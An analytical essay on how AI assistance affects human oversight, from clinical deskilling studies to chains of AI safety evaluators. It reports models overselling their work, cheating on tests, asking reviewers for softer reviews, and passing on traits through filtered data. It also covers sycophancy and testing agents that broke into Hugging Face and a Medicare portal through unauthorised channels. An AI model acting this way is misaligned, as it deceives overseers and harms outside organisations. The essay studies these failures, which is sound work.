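In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the ones a company would most want a person to check. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers, they did much better on the 46 but not noticeably better on the 76. Seeing the model's answers led them to adopt wrong ones more often than not. The help was useful overall, but people were there to guard against the model's errors, and they added little protection.

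Presenting an AI's help differently can prevent over-reliance, but the help may then stop being useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether statements were factually correct. They relied too heavily on an AI when they saw its full verdict, but not when they saw two contrasting verdicts presented as a debate. With the debate, however, they did about as well as with no help, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the debate.

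A more encouraging result comes from law. A court can issue a default judgment when one side fails to respond to a claim, but somebody has to check that the case meets a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. When they worked with it, they sometimes accepted its mistakes but caught most of them, and on most requirements they did better than the AI alone. This may be because they had definite requirements to check, one at a time. The laboratory's staff either have no such list for deciding whether B is safe or have one they wrote with A's help.

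All three studies measured people's accuracy while they had access to an AI. A person who relies too heavily on an AI's answers may still be as capable as before when working without it, in which case the remedy is to change how the AI presents its answers. Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they have lost any ability.

### After the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy gives researchers a good chance to do this, because doctors performed it for decades without AI and often still do. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. Hospitals have recently added software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

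The best-known evidence of a lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss. The Polish study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres adopted the software with those done in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before adoption and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

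If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods, so they may have differed, and other changes at the centres or the time of year might explain part of the drop.

A doctor would have trouble noticing such a decline in her own work. She doesn't see the adenomas she misses, and if she finds fewer, it looks to her the same as having healthier patients. The Polish researchers could see a drop because the hospitals had records from before they introduced AI.

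In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, in a comparison planned in advance. The study covered the periods before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

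| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Some of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but their patients in that phase were older and more often had symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34), so the trial gave no clear evidence that the doctors had lost or gained skill.

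This null result weakens the case for a general loss of skill, but doesn't refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the software.

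One small study points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily matter as much as the training. Still, AI could plausibly teach beginners by pointing out what they have overlooked, and make experts less attentive by saving them the trouble of looking.

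Finding polyps is also a much narrower ability than forming sound beliefs. The largest body of evidence on how AI affects beliefs comes from ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave the user with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgments and actions that weren't really the user's own. They called this potential for disempowerment.

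Severe cases were rare. The potential for severe distortion of reality appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable appeared in about one in 300. Software development, which made up around 40% of use, carried very little risk. Conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened were rarer than those with the potential for it. But at a rate of one in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

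Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. But the study can't show that anyone's judgment suffered lasting damage, because it examined conversations rather than following people over time. Someone who ended a conversation with a strange belief may have dropped it by the next morning. People already losing touch with reality may also seek out such conversations, in which case the AI may have reinforced the problem without causing it.

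### The people who oversee AI

None of these studies tested whether the judgment of people whose job is to oversee AI systems changes over months or years. The participants were mostly survey volunteers, hired raters and doctors. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but their experiments don't test this.

Expert overseers could be more resistant than the people in these studies, because they expect AI systems to make mistakes and some look for those mistakes all day. But they spend far more time with AI than a volunteer who chats for 14 minutes, and they get much less feedback than a doctor, who can send a polyp to a pathologist and learn what it was. The staff who approve B may wait years to learn whether they were right.

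A laboratory could adapt the colonoscopy studies to test its own staff. Before introducing A, it would ask them to find planted faults in raw records of model behaviour without AI help. It would then give A's summaries to a randomly chosen half of the staff and retest everyone on new records every few months, again without AI help. If the staff initially found 80% of the faults, the laboratory would need roughly 290 judgments from each half to distinguish a fall to 70% from chance by the usual statistical standards. It would need more in practice, because several judgments by the same person aren't independent. Someone other than A would also have to choose the faults, because A might leave out the same kinds that its summaries omit.

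The hardest part would be keeping half the staff from using A while their colleagues worked faster with it. A laboratory that gave A to everyone could still compare each person's scores with their earlier ones, as the Norwegian trial did, but only if it had tested them before introducing A.

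## How errors pass from AI evaluators to successor systems

Even if the laboratory's staff kept all their skills, they couldn't read every record of B's behaviour, so they would still rely largely on A's research to decide whether to deploy B. If that research contained a mistake they missed, they might deploy B when it wasn't safe, and B would then help them decide whether to trust its successor, C.

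In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that such mistakes could lead a company to deploy a badly misaligned system while sincerely believing it is safe. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that AI-run safety research could go catastrophically wrong even if the systems doing it are not scheming, whereas many warnings about such research concern deliberate sabotage.

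### A chain of assessments

The plan they criticise begins with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and that people have confirmed are not scheming. The first of these, Agent 0, works with human researchers to figure out how to align Agent 1 and to gather evidence on whether the attempt succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any human. People do a smaller share of the work each time. Proponents hope that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the last one will always be able to do the research needed to align it.

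Each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues express as the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. It could be a formal report, a collection of test results or one person's judgment. The company needs the assessment to show a low risk and to be calibrated, meaning that across many assessments, about 5% of the systems given a 5% risk would be scheming. If the next agent, Agent 1, will do safety research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research. An assessment could therefore be right about Agent 1's motives and still too optimistic about what Agent 1 will report on Agent 2.

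Claude already helps build and test its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains an error nobody has found. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or people might find no way to align the next system, in which case they would at least know they had failed.

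Such an error can outlast the system that made it. Suppose system A designs an honesty test that scores systems on whether they admit their mistakes when asked. System B always does so but never volunteers its mistakes, so it scores well and the laboratory deploys it. B later uses the test to evaluate system C. By then dozens of studies have used the test, and nobody thinks to question it. C has the same habit as B and also scores well. Humans currently invent most of the measures that AI agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent more of them, and a flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it.

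### Work that is hard to check

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning experts can agree on whether the result is right. Others are fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Few people could write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

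Researchers can't easily check whether they have interpreted a safety test correctly. A laboratory can't put a successor system in charge of a power grid to see whether it misuses the position. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of the system's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the system would do with real power. Researchers who work on making models more capable seldom face this problem, because they can usually measure the ability they want directly.

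Human scientists make bad judgments too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists can correct such mistakes because they can keep testing their ideas, but an AI laboratory that wrongly deploys a successor system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

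In the early stages of automation, people would still make the most important judgments. But even a job that seems well defined, such as searching for bad behaviour in a model, involves many small decisions about what to look for, how to set up the situation and which results to emphasise. An agent that makes those decisions influences what people conclude from the results.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to find than errors in human research:

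- Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people tend to miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that humans wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A reviewer may not think to check for this.
- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share mistakes.
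- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and nobody can trace all the ways in which the results depend on one another.
- The case for trusting a very capable system may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are stronger than others. The point about approval has some experimental support from the disputed study by Wen and colleagues. The point about volume depends on the company, which could choose to run fewer studies and read them properly. Shared mistakes have one advantage, since somebody who finds the mistake in one study will know to look for it in all the others. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding applies to systems that don't exist yet.

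### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when no study in it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory, which explains a language model's behavior by the character, or "persona", that its training has selected. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead people in the same direction.

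Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that B is as likely to be dangerous as safe before any research. A safe system would pass every study, and a dangerous one would pass each study one time in three. Each pass then triples the odds that B is safe. If the ten studies are independent, ten passes raise those odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, so the chance that B is dangerous falls to about 0.002%.

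Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case even a dangerous system would pass all ten. The chance that a dangerous system passes everything is then

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10002

and the risk after ten passes is 0.10002 ÷ (1 + 0.10002), or about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first figure. Further studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
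|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

If researchers examined the assumption itself and their confidence in it rose from 90% to 95%, the risk would fall to just under 5%, which no number of extra studies could achieve.

The result also depends on how often safe systems pass. Suppose they pass each study three times in four, and dangerous ones pass one time in four. Each pass still favours "safe" by 3 to 1. But even a safe system would have only about a 6% chance of passing all ten, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the studies. The risk comes to about 40%, though a laboratory that saw only the perfect record would probably take it as good news.

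Banks made a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2008. They used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. Even if the calculations were correct for those years, they could badly understate the defaults that would follow when prices fell everywhere at once.

One critic of the paper thought it exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. The critic argued that people will know much AI-made research is poor, even if they can't tell which parts, so they will give it less weight. A million AI-written papers might persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones would. The main harm would be wasted effort, because decision-makers would stay close to their earlier beliefs.

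This is a reasonable prediction about sensible readers, but the result depends on how they discount the research. If they treat each of the ten studies as favouring "safe" by only 1.5 to 1, but still treat the studies as independent, they will put the risk at 1.7%, well below 9%. With twenty studies, they will put it at 0.03%. Being sceptical about each study doesn't protect them from a fault that all the studies share. They would have to limit how far the whole collection could shift their estimate, however many studies it contained.

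The laboratory also cannot easily avoid the problem by asking A to pick out the few studies that matter most. The staff would have less evidence to combine, but they would be trusting A's judgment of which studies they needed to see.

### How current systems report their own work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt describes a milder version of the problem in systems that people already use. He writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. When he asked a model to set up some new computers with an existing script, the script failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. On another occasion, he asked a model to combine several approaches that other models had tried for improving a score. One approach had got its high score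 by blatant cheating. The new model recognised this and told him as soon as he asked, but it had not mentioned it before, and he wasted time on the combined version.

Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped, and that reviewers usually described the results of straightforward tasks fairly accurately. On harder tasks, a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced a reviewer that a model had succeeded when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Models that wrote the instructions for their own reviewers sometimes asked for a less critical review. The reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better.

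Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging projects that had already been running their own periodic reviews. He suspects that work adapted to one kind of review becomes better at getting past others. If so, reviewing work more often could make the final review less likely to catch problems.

This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. He acknowledges in Redwood Research's essay that he gives AI systems unusually long and difficult tasks, often with nobody watching, and that ordinary programming probably causes much less trouble. He saw no sign of deliberate sabotage. He gave about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year, even on tasks that pushed future models just as hard. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where experts disagree and checking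 is not much easier than doing the work. Much of the assessment of B would be this kind of work.

Greenblatt's models usually admitted a problem when he asked about it directly, which is encouraging because a person who asks the right question can still get the truth. But he knew what to ask because he had his own idea of what good work looked like. The laboratory's staff got much of their idea of good work from A, so they may not know what to ask.

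Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures from the companies' own tests. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and 12.5% of the time when told not to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates for that model of 37.5% without an instruction not to cheat and 20% with one, compared with 45% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

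These rates describe extreme cases, because the researchers chose tasks on which models could only cheat or admit failure. The cheating was also easy to detect, since any claim of success had to be false. The rates are therefore evidence that models will misreport their work under pressure, but not that people would fail to notice.

Opus 5 did better on Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour than the company's earlier models. It tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored during internal use. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. False confidence is much more harmful in a safety assessment than in a trivia answer.

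### Judges that resemble what they judge

Using one AI to check another works best if the two make different mistakes. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked language models to rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above those by other models or people, although human judges thought them about equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger.

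A laboratory can keep a model from favouring its own writing by choosing a different model as judge. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for how capable those models are. It also finds that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have improved. An evaluator and its successor would probably be similar in many ways, since the same company would build both from much of the same data. The evaluator could then give the successor's errors good marks without favouring it on purpose.

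Neither study tested safety assessments, and preferring a familiar style of summary is very different from overlooking a dangerous motive. Still, an AI judge is least useful where it misses the same problems as the system it judges.

An earlier system can also affect a later one directly, by producing its training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text that other models had generated. People can filter such text for anything objectionable, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that filtering may not be enough. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. After this training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

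In one experiment, researchers deliberately made a "teacher" model misaligned, had it generate numbers, and filtered out those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A "student" model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The mathematics helps to explain how this can happen. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's by a small step Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output has then changed by about JΔ, where J describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student starts learning to copy the new output, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

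Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

Copying the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away, because the movement towards the teacher is proportional to a squared length, which can't be negative. This argument holds only for small steps and a shared starting point. In the experiments, the effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

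That limits the danger for the laboratory. If it built B from scratch, B might not pick up A's habits in this way, though B could still learn them from text that visibly showed them. If the laboratory made B by further training the model behind A, data written by A could pass on a trait that nobody could find by reading the data.

### Failures with a score

AI systems can do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, invented claims, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

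The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents had an advantage, since they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. The results are still impressive evidence that AI can speed up part of safety research.

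The agents could make progress because people had already identified these failures and written tests for them. Each failure had three to five public tests that approached it from different directions. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the results of the three tests with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A method that raised scores on two tests by 60% and left the third unchanged would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on the easy tests alone. The agent also had to preserve the model's other abilities, and it got its scores from a separate program that kept the test questions hidden. Each training run took about half an hour, so a bad idea wasted little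 time.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions remove most of the fuzzy judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. They warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to check, and that agents can't improve a score for a failure nobody has thought to measure. When they let agents work on just one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A laboratory with a single, slightly wrong measure of honesty could therefore see the score rise without getting a more honest system.

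In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. This comes close to the chain from A to B. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on that same audit. The results on small models are more convincing because Chen and colleagues kept the audit as a separate test in those experiments.

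Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, though some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Opus 4.8 had proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating it couldn't recognise.

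### Failures in plain sight

AI systems do much worse when nobody can give them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an Opus 4.8 agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

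One agent tried several ways of using a model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The same leap would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where a laboratory might look for scheming in six ways, find none, and conclude that B wasn't scheming.

In other respects the study is evidence against Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody mistook the bad research for good. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. If anything, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they identified many of the faults that human experts later criticized. The agents mostly responded by adding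 caveats instead of changing their approach.

But the AI reviewers may have just been strict. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The human reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, an advantage the laboratory's staff would lack. Automated research that fails this obviously would delay a safety programme without misleading it. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe begins when the work is good enough to convince such experts but still wrong.

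### Training a better judge than oneself

People might avoid that danger by training an AI to judge safety arguments better than they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, doubted that they could do this. In an exchange with Joshua Clymer, who had proposed the argument by induction for "passing the buck" to AI, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones.

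He gave the example of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work and had in 2020 supported research that put human-level AI at around 2050. Suppose the foundation wanted an AI that would tell it honestly if this forecast was groundless. It could train the AI only on its own writings and opinions, and whenever it held an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges would give the prize to somebody reassuring. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to reassure the judges too. Others objected that 2050 had been the middle of a wide range of estimates, but the example doesn't depend on whether the forecast was bad.

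Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear wouldn't work. He suggested starting with an AI that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher doing three months' work. Several copies could together create and check an AI that does six months' work. That AI could help create one that does a year's work, and so on up to decades. Each AI would have to judge a successor only slightly beyond itself. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government of geniuses. Clymer replied that his plan relied on each system being trustworthy, not on the weaker ones controlling the stronger.

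Another participant objected that ten people with three months each can't always do what one person does in a longer stretch, because some work has to happen in order and each person can pass on only part of what they have learned. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably a poor approach and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expected developers to train AI mostly on problems with checkable answers and then a little on harder questions.

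His more important reply was that people could train an AI to imitate how they improve their opinions, instead of training it on the opinions they hold now. They could watch whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans would. If it did, and it wasn't scheming, he would trust it to reach conclusions about as good as people would reach with much more time.

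This answer has some merit, because people can often recognise good reasoning without knowing the conclusion in advance. They could also test an AI's reasoning on old questions. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have trained an AI on material from before 2010, shown it the next ten years of evidence in order, and compared its forecasts with what happened. But the laboratory has no such record of whether a system like B will behave well once it has real power. The staff would have to hope that good judgment on questions with known answers carries over to this question, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict when it will. For example, a model could learn to forecast the results of existing honesty tests perfectly without being able to design a test that reveals whether a system is honest.

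Clymer thought the main problem for humans was making sure the first systems weren't scheming. One participant asked what he would do if a detector caught one. Training the system until the detector stopped flagging it might only teach it to hide better. Someone else suggested keeping the detector out of training, discarding any model it flagged, and starting again with a different training method. If 50 out of 100 candidate models are scheming and the detector catches 40 of them with no false alarms, discarding those leaves 60 models, 10 of them scheming. If the developers instead trained all 100 against the detector, in the worst case all 100 would pass and 50 would still be scheming. Even the better method becomes less reliable with repetition, because developers who keep searching for a model that passes will sometimes find a scheming one that the detector misses.

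According to Bowkis and colleagues, solving that problem would leave another. One participant in the exchange illustrated it by imagining a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy. If the musician ruined it, nobody would conclude that the kindness had been fake. The musician lacked the skills for the job, and observing their kindness hadn't tested those skills.

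## How long a hidden failure lasts and which checks shorten the time

Detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act. A laboratory that approves a flawed successor system will normally review it again, and the staff may then find what they missed the first time. Repeated reviews can keep the lag short as long as the reviewers' judgment stays about as good as it was, but a self-concealing failure makes that judgment worse.

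### Repeated reviews

If the staff review B every month, and each review has the same independent chance s of finding a failure, the chance that the failure survives n reviews is (1 − s)ⁿ. Finding it takes an average of 1/s reviews, which is 1.25 if s is 80%, 3.3 if s is 30% and 10 if s is 10%. Repeated reviews will eventually find the failure, so a laboratory can rely on a mediocre test if the failure does little harm in the meantime. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because reviewers who don't know that a kind of fault exists may miss it every month.

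Now suppose the failure halves the sensitivity after each review it survives, perhaps because the staff take a little more of their idea of "safe" from A's summaries each month. The chance that nobody ever finds it is

(1 − s) × (1 − s/2) × (1 − s/4) × (1 − s/8) × …

This product never reaches zero. It comes to about 8% if sensitivity starts at 80%, and about 51% if it starts at 30%. The starting figures and the halving are invented, but they show how differently the two cases develop:

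| Chance that the failure is still hidden | Constant 80% | 80%, halving | Constant 30% | 30%, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 review | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| After 2 reviews | 4% | 12% | 49% | 60% |
| After 5 reviews | 0.03% | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| After 10 reviews | practically zero | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Forever | zero | 8% | zero | 51% |

Early reviews matter most because the sensitivities of all later reviews, s/2 + s/4 + s/8 and so on, add up to no more than s, the sensitivity of the first review. One extra review at the start, at the full 30% sensitivity, would cut the chance of permanent concealment from 51% to 36%. The same review after five halvings would have a sensitivity below 1% and make almost no difference.

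Whether reviewing more often helps depends on what reduces the staff's sensitivity. If the cause is months of working with A, three independent reviews a month would cut the 51% to about 13%, because the staff would fit in more attempts before each halving of their sensitivity. If the reviews themselves are the cause, extra ones only use up the remaining sensitivity sooner. That could happen if the staff learned from A's write-up of each review, or if repeated reviews made the work more likely to get past reviewers, as Greenblatt suspected of his AI-run projects.

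Sensitivity might also fall more slowly than this. If it were 30% divided by the number of the review, so 30% in the first, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, detection would again be certain eventually. But about 19% of failures would still be hidden after 100 monthly reviews, or more than eight years.

### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

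OpenAI trains its chatbots by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

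Before release, the new model did well on the company's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

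OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The problem was therefore recognized about three days after the release began.

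This failure partly concealed itself. The A/B test relied on users' approval, which training had made the model better at winning, so the fault improved the result of a test that might have revealed it. But there is no sign that it permanently damaged anyone's standards. The testers knew earlier versions of the model and had a written standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Their judgment still worked, but the company gave it too little weight.

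The failure was also unusually easy to notice once it reached the public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the flattery was crude enough for many of them to recognise. A milder version, like the sycophancy Cheng and colleagues measured in leading models, might have lasted much longer, because nobody could see the pattern in a single conversation.

OpenAI concluded that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. Relying on real use is reasonable for a chatbot that the company can replace in a day, but it is a poor plan for the laboratory's B, which might do irreversible harm before anyone finds the problem.

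### Acts that left records

In 2026, companies took longer to recognise several much more conspicuous failures, in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems. Such intrusions leave records that people can examine later.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system was responsible. The company didn't know which model the system used.

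OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July. The next day, after contacting Hugging Face about login details it had found, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack, and it announced this on 21 July. Tracing the attack took nine days from its start. An outsider noticed the intrusion first, but only OpenAI had the records that showed where it came from.

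OpenAI had received earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and cases of agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

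On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and let testing resume. The people leading the response didn't know about the agents' message channel. The lag was about eight weeks, counting from the first sighting in late May. More sensitive monitoring alone might not have shortened it, because people had already noticed something wrong, but those able to stop the tests hadn't understood what it meant.

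In the second incident, on 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this in a review of its models' behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that the security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August.

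The Australian authorities couldn't act yet, because OpenAI didn't tell them for another four weeks. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The lag was therefore at most 54 days for the developer and about 12 weeks for the agency that had to fix the portal. The government's systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister promised to investigate why.

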